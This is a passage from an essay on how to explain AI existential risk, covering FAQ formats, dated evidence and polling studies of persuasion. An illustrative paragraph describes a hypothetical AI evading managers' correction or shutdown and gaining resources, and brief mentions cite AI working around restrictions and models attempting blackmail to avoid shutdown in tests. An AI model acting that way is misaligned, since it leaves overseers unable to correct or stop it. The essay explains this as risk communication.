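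The writer also chooses the questions, and may leave out some that readers would ask. One commenter asked Alexander to add a question about why very smart people in high places say there is no problem. Another complained that the FAQ hardly discusses agency, although a reader could easily accept that AI will be very intelligent but doubt that it will pursue goals. To find gaps like this, a writer can list the premises and check that at least one question challenges each of them.

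The video-maker Rob Miles started AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that had 280 answers at its soft launch in 2023 and hundreds more in draft. Visitors can begin anywhere, and each answer leads to further questions. But one visitor commented under the launch announcement that it was impossible to tell which questions belonged under which, and that this discouraged them from reading everything on a subtopic. A site like this may contain all the premises of an argument, but readers may not be able to see which ones the conclusion needs.

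The team later wrote two introductions with a fixed order, and asked for comments on them in *Community Feedback Request*. One is a 16-minute narrative for people who will read only one article. The other is a series of 14 three-to-five-minute articles. The first page of the series, *Intro to AI safety*, starts with what is in effect a short argument: AI far smarter than people may arrive soon, it may end up opposed to us, the consequences could include extinction, and humanity has no real plan.

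Yudkowsky and Soares split their explanation between a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a set of online answers. Soares says in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the book has about 60,000 words. Before it came out, MIRI expected the online answers to total between 150,000 and 300,000 words. *Resources for Introduction*, the first of these online supplements, tells readers that they aren't meant to read all the online material from end to end, because the book covers the core argument.

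This works well for people who own the book, but some readers may come to the website first. *Resources for Chapter 5* leaves out an AI's motive for wiping us out, and *Resources for Chapter 6* leaves out how it could beat humanity in a fight, because the book covers both. Newcomers are likely to ask these questions early, so a free page should answer them, even if only in a paragraph.

Critics may also miss or reject a published answer. Clara Collier objected in a review of the book that the most advanced AI systems learn from human writing, which contains human values. Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied in a discussion under its fundraising post (MIRI, 2025) that the online answers for three chapters had covered this point exhaustively long before the review. Whether Collier missed those answers or disagreed with them, people who read only the review saw the objection without the reply.

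### What readers do with each form

Alexander's experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. He assigned about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, one of five texts based on the last digit of their date of birth. The texts were the draft FAQ, the three essays and an unrelated piece. Across all five groups, 70 per cent said they had finished their text and another 22 per cent said they had read at least half. Alexander found that readers of the four texts about AI did not differ significantly in how concerned they were afterwards.

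There is no good evidence that questions and answers persuade people better or worse than an essay does. The experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the format, because the texts also differed in author, content and length. Cantor said that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others and did only slightly worse, which is mildly encouraging for short explainers. The participants were also unusual, since they already read Alexander's blog and only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate. Several commenters said they preferred the FAQ, and one looked forward to sending it to sceptical friends, which suggests that a format can be good for sharing without being more persuasive.

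Visitors to a website seem to be less patient. Steven Kaas, who led the editors of AISafety.info, wrote in a comment on the project's funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, that the site had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days in 2023. He warned that this number was a poor guide to the longer term. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a set of unsigned notes, describes visits in the summer of 2024 that involved the site's chatbot. Many were "fleetingly brief". Some people chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked another, and those who did nearly always chose a suggested one again.

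This is weak evidence, because the notes don't give counts and some of the recordings were developers' tests. If the pattern is typical, though, few visitors piece the argument together from separate answers. The suggested questions largely determine what visitors read, and they may read only the first answer.

For most writers, combining the two forms is probably best. The short argument goes at the top, followed by a brief essay with the premises as headings and a few collapsible questions under each. A commenter on AISafety.info's introductions recommended collapsible sections because people won't finish an article that answers every objection, but they won't be persuaded by one that leaves out their pet objection. A closed question takes up one line and still shows doubters that there is a reply. The same commenter thought that many of these sections would put off a general audience,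 so three or four per premise may be enough.

### Rewriting one premise

*Why would an AI do bad things?*, a page from a test copy of AISafety.info, shows how quickly technical terms accumulate. It describes intelligence and morality as "orthogonal", combines this with the "complexity of value", and then introduces instrumental convergence. As a single premise, the reasoning would look something like this:

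> An advanced AI's final goals will probably differ from ours because of orthogonality and the complexity of value, and instrumental convergence will then lead it to act against us.

Orthogonality here means that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The complexity of value means that what people care about is too varied to put into a simple instruction. Defining these terms shows that the sentence makes two claims, that the AI's goals will be wrong and that wrong goals will lead to conflict. Each claim needs its own support, so the rewrite below covers only the second.

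*Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us*, one of the site's newer articles, starts from a natural expectation, which is that an AI with different goals would go off and do its own thing while people tried again with a new one. Most readers will put this more bluntly and say that we could just switch it off. A version for them might read:

> An AI with the wrong goals could have reason to take control from people. Imagine that a company lets an AI run its factories, and the AI ends up caring more about output than the company intended. If the managers notice, they will correct or replace it, and output will fall. The AI therefore has a reason to stop them from noticing or from being able to act, even if it doesn't hate them or fear death. More money and computers would also help it, as they would help with most goals. An AI that cared enough about leaving people in charge would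 not act on these reasons, but as of December 2026 nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will care that much. Why not just switch it off? People should, if they find out in time, but an AI that can run factories can also work out that they will switch it off if it misbehaves early. It might do its job well until the company depended on it and had no easy way to stop it. In incidents that Anthropic described in October 2026, its AI worked around restrictions to finish a task. That is far less serious than taking control, but it shows that an AI can treat a limit as an obstacle.

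The factory replaces three technical terms, and readers don't have to imagine anything as odd as a world full of paperclips. The wording "could have reason to" and the sentence about an AI that cares about leaving people in charge keep the premise no stronger than its support. The objection is written as a question that readers can skip, with no suggestion that they were already thinking of it.

### How support goes out of date

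In February 2026 Linch wrote that AI matched or nearly matched skilled professionals at several things, including competition mathematics. That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *Understanding AI* reported it that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Linch's comparison was out of date within nine months, but it began "As of February 2026", so readers can see when it was made and that the premise it supports has become stronger since. Without the date, they might conclude that the author doesn't follow the subject.

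Parts of Alexander's FAQ have gone out of date over ten years. Its second question begins "AIs aren't as smart as rats", and the answer says that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. An editor later added a note, now also out of date, that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored better than 89 per cent of people on the American bar exam.

Some of the reasoning has also aged, which is harder to fix with a note. Alexander argued that computers follow instructions exactly, without interpreting them, so an AI whose only goal was to cure cancer might launch nuclear missiles, because dead people don't have cancer. Chatbot users now know that these systems usually understand what people mean. Alexander's better point is that understanding a purpose is different from sharing it. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but they use contraception anyway.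 A new edition could keep this point and cut the missile example.

If an explainer isn't updated, readers may even take that as evidence against its conclusion. In 2023, a LessWrong user who often recommended the FAQ to laypeople wished for a more up-to-date one. Ten months later, another commenter asked whether one existed yet and suggested that people might be struggling to write a good case because the case was weak. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* warns that some of the works it lists are more than five years old, and that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* says little about modern deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Such a warning at least keeps readers from mistaking an old argument for the best current one.

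Details that add little to the argument can do the most damage when they go out of date. Near the end, Sabien writes that there are basically no laws to stop AI developers from doing what they want, and that fewer than a hundred people in the world work full-time on technical AI safety. None of the ten steps depends on these claims, but a reader who has heard of one AI law may start to doubt the rest. *AI may pursue goals*, another AISafety.info article, uses OpenAI's Operator as an example of an agent, and products like this disappear or change names quickly.

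Newer evidence can also support the sceptic. Linch wrote that almost all leading models would attempt blackmail in some tests to avoid being shut down. A few months later, Kutasov and colleagues reported that better training had made this rare in some Claude models. An author who updates the evidence about what AI can do, but not the blackmail example, makes the case look stronger than it is.

A premise lasts longer if it describes an aim or a general difficulty and leaves recent examples to the supporting text, where the author can replace them. The safest examples are past events described with their dates, because they can't become false, though they may come to look unimpressive. Claims about what AI can't do are the riskiest examples to use.

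| Wording that dates quickly | Wording that lasts |
|---|---|
| AI is now about as good as professionals at mathematics. | In February 2026 AI was about level with professionals at competition mathematics. That November, a mathematician used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. |
| Agents such as Operator can use a web browser. | Companies sell AI that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. |
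| We will soon have superintelligence. | Several companies are trying to build superintelligence. I think they will probably succeed by 2040. |
| Nobody can control AI. | As of December 2026, no developer can guarantee what goals a new AI system will have. |

The claim in the last row needs the most attention because a research result could weaken it at any time. Its author should say what kind of result would weaken it, such as a method that reliably predicts how an AI will behave in situations unlike its training, and check for one at every update.

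Each answer on a question-and-answer site needs its own date, since people often arrive from a search engine and never see the front page. Each answer also has to be kept up to date, so a writer with a few hours a month for this should publish ten answers rather than three hundred.

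## Testing whether a short argument changes minds

An author can't tell from rereading a short argument whether it changes minds, and comments are a poor guide because readers who lose interest rarely leave one. A better test is to ask people what they think, show them the argument and ask again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling that used this method in 2024 to test the ten arguments Grace and Young had collected. The pollsters found the results confusing, and the reasons are useful to anyone planning a similar test.

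### The AI Impacts polls

About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. They first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of the ten collected arguments or a control text, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. They then estimated the probability again. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and did not analyse the data carefully or check for errors.

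In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent (about 100) gave a higher probability the second time, 15 per cent (about 75) gave a lower one and 65 per cent didn't change their answer. The average for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least as wide as 100 to 75 would appear about 7 per cent of the time. This suggests a small upward effect, but it could be luck.

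Participants' first answers were high, averaging 24 per cent with a median of 11 per cent. A commenter doubted that people meant these figures, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really believed there was an 11 per cent chance of extinction. Some participants may also have read "substantially disempowered" as something much milder than extinction.

The control text had the same introduction as the others, which announced an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom), so two of the real arguments did worse than a text that didn't argue for any danger. It also ranked third from the top for being "compelling", perhaps because participants thought it was a good argument about music. The ratings hardly separated the texts anyway,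 since all eleven averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their p(doom) from 26 per cent to zero. An author should therefore not treat test readers' answers to "Did you find this convincing?" as evidence that the text convinced them.

The texts fell into three rough groups by their effect on p(doom):

| Effect on p(doom) | What the text was about |
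|---|---|
| Highest | People using new power in ways that others would find catastrophic; AI speeding up other dangerous technologies; events moving too fast for people to control |
| Middle | AI as a second species; competent agents with bad goals; people handing decisions to AI that makes them better |
| Lowest | Systems whose workings nobody understands; competition; AI having large impacts; music (the control); expert opinion, which came last |

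AI Impacts describes the top group as normal human processes getting out of hand. This fits Nielsen's view that many people find rogue AI implausible but would accept a danger that comes from human misuse. But competition is also a normal human process, and the argument about it did badly. The wording may be the reason, since the version in the published list is only two lines long and never says that anything catastrophic will happen. The poll used only one text for each idea, so we can't tell from it whether an argument did badly because of the idea or because of how it was written.

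The poor result for expert opinion is surprising because campaigners so often appeal to it. The commenter who doubted the high first answers suggested an explanation. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of the "substantial credence" that experts place on extinction. Someone who had just answered 11 or 24 per cent would learn that experts were less worried, and would lower their estimate if they trusted experts. If so, the text may have worked as an appeal to authority, but the experts' figure was lower than most readers' first answers. Writers who want to cite a survey of experts should first find out what their readers already believe.

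### How the answer boxes changed the results

AI Impacts had people answer by typing in a text box, moving a slider or choosing a button that showed a range. Many more people changed their answers with a slider, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with text boxes, which was unexpected because a range such as 5 to 25 per cent should hide small changes.

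People who answered with buttons also gave substantially lower first answers. Two of the buttons were for "less than 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", which may have made low figures seem more normal. Other surveys have found a far larger effect of this kind. When college graduates gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 2 per cent. When a follow-up survey listed examples of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

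People who have never thought about a question don't have a precise probability in mind, so the design of the form influences their answers. A test can still compare two texts if everyone uses the same answer format, but it can't establish the public's p(doom). A text box is probably the safest format, since it suggests no particular figure and people can repeat their first answer exactly.

### What happened when readers saw counterarguments

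In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Among participants who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. A split that uneven would occur about once in 80 times if both directions were equally likely. In the second and fourth rounds, AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, and p(doom) rose overall.

AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the difference, which is plausible but not established. It compared people from different rounds instead of randomly assigning people in the same round to one version or the other. Other differences between the rounds could have contributed, including who happened to take part, and 40 people is a very small group. Seventy per cent of those who saw counterarguments changed their answer, compared with 35 per cent in the main round. Objections might make more people reconsider,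 but heavier use of sliders would also produce more changes.

If the effect is real, the layout may have made it larger. The objections came last with no replies, and some were much longer than the argument they addressed. In Grace and Young's published list, the "large impacts" argument is 23 words long and the objections to it total about 100.

After counterarguments reversed the result, another commenter suggested following each one with a reply. Replies might simply reverse it again, but the commenter hoped they would mostly cancel the effect of a counterargument merely being there and leave readers with a better understanding of the argument. Experiments on other subjects offer some support. On average, messages that raise objections and answer them persuade more people than messages that raise none, while messages that leave objections unanswered persuade fewer.

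A four-line argument has no room for objections, so a writer can defend leaving them all out if the argument links to an explainer that covers them. Leaving them out of the explainer is harder to defend, because readers will assume that the author has told them about any serious problems. The author should include the objections there, answer those that have good replies, and admit when there is no good reply. A test may show that fewer readers then agree, but this is no reason to hide a real weakness, since readers who become less confident after learning about it have understood the text correctly.

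### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened when people spent over an hour hearing the case. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

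Attendees answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. This makes the change look bigger than it was, since the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. When people choose from a few wide ranges, the median can jump 20 points if a handful of people near the middle move up one range. Altogether, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change theirs.

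People who said that they had known little about the subject moved the most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it shows very little. The pattern in the other rows is much clearer, and it makes sense that an argument would have the most effect on people who hadn't heard it before. But the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little beforehand, which alone would create some link between low familiarity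 and a large shift.

The study has more serious problems as evidence that the argument persuades people. Its two authors were the speaker and the moderator. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group. After an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who were bored or unconvinced may have been more likely to skip the second.

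Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selected audience, the missing responses and the social pressure. They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upward than if both directions were equally likely. That figure is correct for 29 people moving up and 6 moving down. It is strong evidence that the changes weren't random, but it doesn't help determine whether the talk, the discussion or the setting caused them.

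The share of people who didn't change their answer was similar in the two studies, at 61 per cent at Harvard and 65 per cent in the AI Impacts main round. Among those who did change, nearly five people moved up for each one who moved down at Harvard, compared with four for every three in the poll. Soares was at Harvard to answer Kestin's counterarguments, so the difference may be because objections are less persuasive when someone replies to them. A sympathetic audience could also explain it.

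*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, an earlier test described in a forum post titled *Paper Summary*, covered ten surveys of 50 people each, in which participants saw media items about AI risk. The researchers counted an effect whenever someone's estimate rose, and no effect if it stayed the same or fell. Other authors should avoid this method. On the main measure, between 26 and 64 per cent of people became more aware of the risk, depending on the item. By the same rule, the AI Impacts poll raised awareness in 20 per cent of people, and the result would leave out the 15 per cent who became less worried. If people answered with a slider, even a text with no effect would appear to raise awareness in many of them, because some answers would rise by chance.

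### Random assignment, a control text and a check on understanding

A better test starts by randomly assigning people to texts within a single round. The groups will be alike on average in their politics, their knowledge of AI and their willingness to please researchers, so a large enough difference between them afterwards can be attributed to the texts. For example, a researcher could test the effect of counterarguments by randomly giving people the argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and replies.

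The versions of an argument being tested should differ in only one respect. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) cites a good example, a study comparing AIDS advertisements with and without an explicit recommendation to use condoms. If one version of an AI argument has a different conclusion, a friendlier tone and an extra premise, researchers won't know which change caused any difference in the results.

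The control text shows how much people's answers change just from reading something and answering the question twice. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May used a passage from a middle-school physics textbook as one of their control texts to test arguments for giving to charity. For AI risk, a neutral passage about AI would be a stricter comparison, because thinking about AI for a minute might itself make people more worried. The music text used by AI Impacts is stricter still, since people had been told to expect an argument for danger. The control text should be about as long as the argument, and researchers should report the difference between the two groups' changes. If the control group's average rises by 1 point and the argument group's by 1.3, the argument has added 0.3 points.

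AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument, but people often think they understand things they don't. It is better to ask them to pick the argument's conclusion from four sentences, or to say which of several claims it relied on. If half of them choose "AI will become conscious and hate us", the author needs to rewrite the text before measuring anything else. But researchers shouldn't drop those who fail the check from the main result. The argument may be harder to follow than the control text about physics, so removing people who misunderstood it would mean comparing an unusually attentive group with everyone who read the control text. Researchers can report the result for everyone first and then separately for those who passed.

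### How many people a test needs

The number of people depends mostly on how small a difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers vary by about 25 points and two groups differ by 5 points, *d* is 0.2. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately:

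*n* = 16 / *d*²

This gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Lehr (1992) proposed the rule for rough estimates in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, and *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. The numerator of the full formula includes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7, and Lehr rounds this to 16. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no difference, and the 0.84 provides the 80 per cent power.

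| Difference (*d*) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

The figure for 0.3 uses the unrounded 15.7. Because *d* is squared, halving the difference makes the test four times as large.

The AI Impacts main round had 500 people and eleven texts, or about 45 people per text. It could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more between two texts, a remarkably large effect for a paragraph that takes a minute to read. The poll had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3, and about a 16 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2. Eleven texts can be paired in 55 ways, so about three pairs would look significantly different even if all the texts were equally good. The ranking is a reasonable source of ideas for another test, but it gives an author little reason to choose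 the argument that came second over the one that came sixth.

The poll can detect smaller differences when comparing the control text with all ten arguments together, because about 455 people read one of the arguments. But the control group is small, so the poll can still reliably detect only differences with a *d* of about 0.44 or more. The rise of 1.3 points is far below this. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess), a true difference of 1.3 points would be a *d* of about 0.05, and a test would need nearly 6,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

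Researchers who want to compare two versions of an argument should expect small differences. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or include opposing arguments. For a typical choice, the average difference was a correlation of about 0.10, or a *d* of 0.2, which takes 400 people per group to detect. The option that did better on average did worse in some cases. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that small differences don't mean messages fail to persuade, because both versions can work well.

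A test needs fewer people if it also asks for their views beforehand. If first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, taking the first answers into account roughly halves the number needed. But some people will repeat their first answer to look consistent, and others will guess what the researcher hopes for. One solution is to ask the first question a few days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

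Small samples also limit tests on specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including a baseline article, and found no significant effect. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text.

### Whether a change of opinion leads to action

Most people who publish an argument for AI risk want readers to do something, such as support a law, donate or change career. Anyone who tests an argument by measuring only opinions assumes that the text that changes opinions most will also lead to the most action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this link in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*.

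Researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, or with one that discussed a neutral subject. The petitions were for causes such as protecting trees and preventing nuclear war. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and submitted the form. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

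The researchers then compared the AI models and persuasion strategies, and found that those that most increased support for a petition were not those that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

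These correlations are uncertain because the experiments had so few conditions. A correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range for the second experiment is wider. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect. However, the experiments could detect a strong relationship, since how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions across the same conditions.

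*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares results within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If that holds for arguments about AI risk, writers can choose between drafts by measuring opinions, which is far cheaper than measuring behaviour. The two sources may disagree because one covers ordinary messages and the other covers conversations in which an AI adapts to each person. Neither tested a short argument for AI risk, so it is safer to measure both opinions and behaviour until someone does.

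Research on charity shows how to test short written arguments. Schwitzgebel and two other philosophers had tried several times to write arguments that would increase donations, and failed. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest with a $1,000 prize for an argument that worked. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that in the first study that followed, 2,161 people read a control text or one of five promising arguments, and could then give away part of a $10 bonus they might receive. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average. If the researchers had stopped after their own failures, they might have concluded that philosophical arguments don't affect giving.

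Their second study gave 8,982 people one of 90 arguments each. About 100 people read each argument, too few to rank the arguments reliably. But the researchers had recorded the features of each argument, so they could compare, for example, all the arguments that mentioned children with all those that didn't. Using many texts for each idea makes it possible to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of one text's wording. Someone who wants to know whether arguments about misuse are more persuasive than arguments about rogue AI would learn more by commissioning twenty short arguments of each kind from different writers than by testing one of each.

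For AI risk, a researcher could let participants donate part of a bonus, sign a petition, email a politician or open a longer explainer. Opening the explainer is a modest result, but it may be what a four-line argument is meant to achieve. Detecting a change in rare actions takes large groups. If 5 per cent of people would sign up for a newsletter after the control text and 8 per cent after the argument, the study would need nearly 1,100 people in each group by the same rule.

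### Whether the effect lasts

AI Impacts and the Harvard organisers both asked their final questions right after people had read or heard the argument, so their data can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from brief alarm.

The best recent evidence on how quickly persuasion fades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its experiments, skilled people or AI systems tried to change strangers' views on British policies in conversations of about 14 minutes. The researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 answered. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers both persuaded people to give more to charity, but about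 four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Some of those people talked with world champion debaters, so a paragraph that takes a minute to read is unlikely to do better. A short argument may still be worth publishing if it leads readers to something longer or if they come across the case again elsewhere. But an author shouldn't call a shift in readers' views a change of mind if it was measured the same afternoon they read the argument.

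The remaining effect is hard to detect because it is so small. Suppose an argument has an immediate effect of 0.3 standard deviations and 14 per cent of it lasts, as in those conversations with the AI. That leaves an effect of 0.042, which would take about 9,000 people in each group to detect reliably. Most organisations can't afford a test that large. Asking people again after two to four weeks is more realistic and would at least show whether the effect disappears almost immediately. Researchers should also check whether similar numbers return from each group, since people annoyed by the argument may not come back.

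### A test that a small group could run

A campaign group that has written a short argument could begin by comparing three texts: a neutral passage about AI, the argument alone, and the argument with two objections and replies. Showing each text to 400 people would take 1,200 participants. The group could pay them £12 an hour, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues paid in the petition experiments. Five minutes would then cost £1 per person, or £1,200 in total, plus the recruitment company's fees. A follow-up three weeks later would cost less, because it would be shorter and some people wouldn't return.

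Before collecting answers, the group should publish its main question, its planned comparisons and the result that would make it drop the argument. Otherwise it will be tempted to report only the measures that happened to rise. Someone with no stake in the result should do the analysis.

A less accurate text can score higher even on a good test, because the test measures persuasion and not accuracy. In the conversations about British policies, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted how far people's views changed, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones. People mostly couldn't tell them apart. An author who keeps whichever draft scores highest could end up with the one that contains the most confidently stated mistakes. The group should check every claim first, and test only versions it would be willing to defend to a well-informed critic.

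## Finding where readers stop agreeing

A test may show that an argument leaves most people unmoved without showing why. Suppose two readers say that AI risk doesn't worry them. Ana thinks that software only does what its programmers tell it to, so she rejects the premise about bad goals. Ben accepts every premise but thinks climate change is more urgent. A clear account of how companies train AI might change Ana's mind, but it wouldn't change Ben's. An author therefore needs to know whether readers reject a premise and, if so, which one.

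### What the public said in 2023

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has unusually detailed evidence about the public's reasons for disagreeing, though it dates from 2023. The CAIS statement is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities had already found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. It then showed the statement to 1,101 new American participants, asked them to explain their answers briefly, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes.

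An explanation could count towards more than one theme. The table's last column matches each theme with the six claims that arguments for AI risk depend on.

| What people said | Share of the 342 | What this rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | No premise |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The conclusion |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Capability, or only the urgency |
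| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Bad goals, or the claim that nobody stops it |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Usually no premise |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | Capability or agency |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No premise |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Power to prevail |

About half of these people mentioned other priorities, said "not yet", or did both. At most 14 per cent gave one of the objections that take up most of the space in explainers, such as that people will control AI or that it isn't sentient.

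The statement itself may have prompted many of the replies about priorities by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Someone who thinks this may still want governments to act on AI. People also already find nuclear war a credible danger. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans were asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. A short argument can avoid the objection by not comparing AI with other dangers, but Rethink Priorities points out that the comparison tells readers that the author means something far worse than lost jobs.

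Many people treated "not yet" as a complete answer, which surprised the researchers. The answer depends on at least two unstated premises, that AI won't become dangerous soon and that people will have time to respond when it does. One participant, who had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, added, "here we are 39 years later". An author may be able to answer this objection by explaining why preparations would take years, without predicting an early date.

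The replies about control contain two objections. Many people thought AI can't do anything its programmers didn't intend, so they rejected the idea that its goals could go wrong. A smaller number thought people could and would regulate it, or asked why they couldn't just switch it off. This second group may agree that the goals could go wrong but expect somebody to step in.

Forty-three per cent of younger participants mentioned other priorities, compared with 28 per cent of older ones. This came from an exploratory analysis, but another result is consistent with it. Kestin and Soares note that 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. However, Harvard undergraduates differ from other voters in much more than age.

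The researchers didn't weight the sample to match the population, and they didn't analyse comments from people who agreed with the statement. They also warn that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. An interviewer can check by asking, "Suppose you learned that nobody could switch the AI off. Would you then agree?" Someone who still says no has a different objection, so a better paragraph about off switches won't persuade them.

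### What newer polls add

YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Android Central reports that 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

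At least 24 per cent must therefore have thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and also likely that people will lose control of it. Some may have answered "somewhat likely" to anything that sounded possible. Others may think that a machine doesn't need to be cleverer than people to escape their control, a reasonable view close to Dung's. For them, an argument that opens with superhuman AI starts with its least believable premise. Fewer of them would reject an argument that used Carlsmith's lower threshold, AI that beats people at some tasks that bring power.

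Poll estimates of how many people are worried differ, mostly because the questions differ. In 2026, 27 per cent of voters in one poll called extinction from AI likely, while YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that some technology would end the human race. In a September poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure, with 73 per cent concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Putting these figures in date order would not show a reliable trend.

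YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the same groups over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. In 2023, sceptics who put other problems first often named climate change, but that may be a poor guess at a sceptic's priorities now.

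### People who accept the conclusion and don't act

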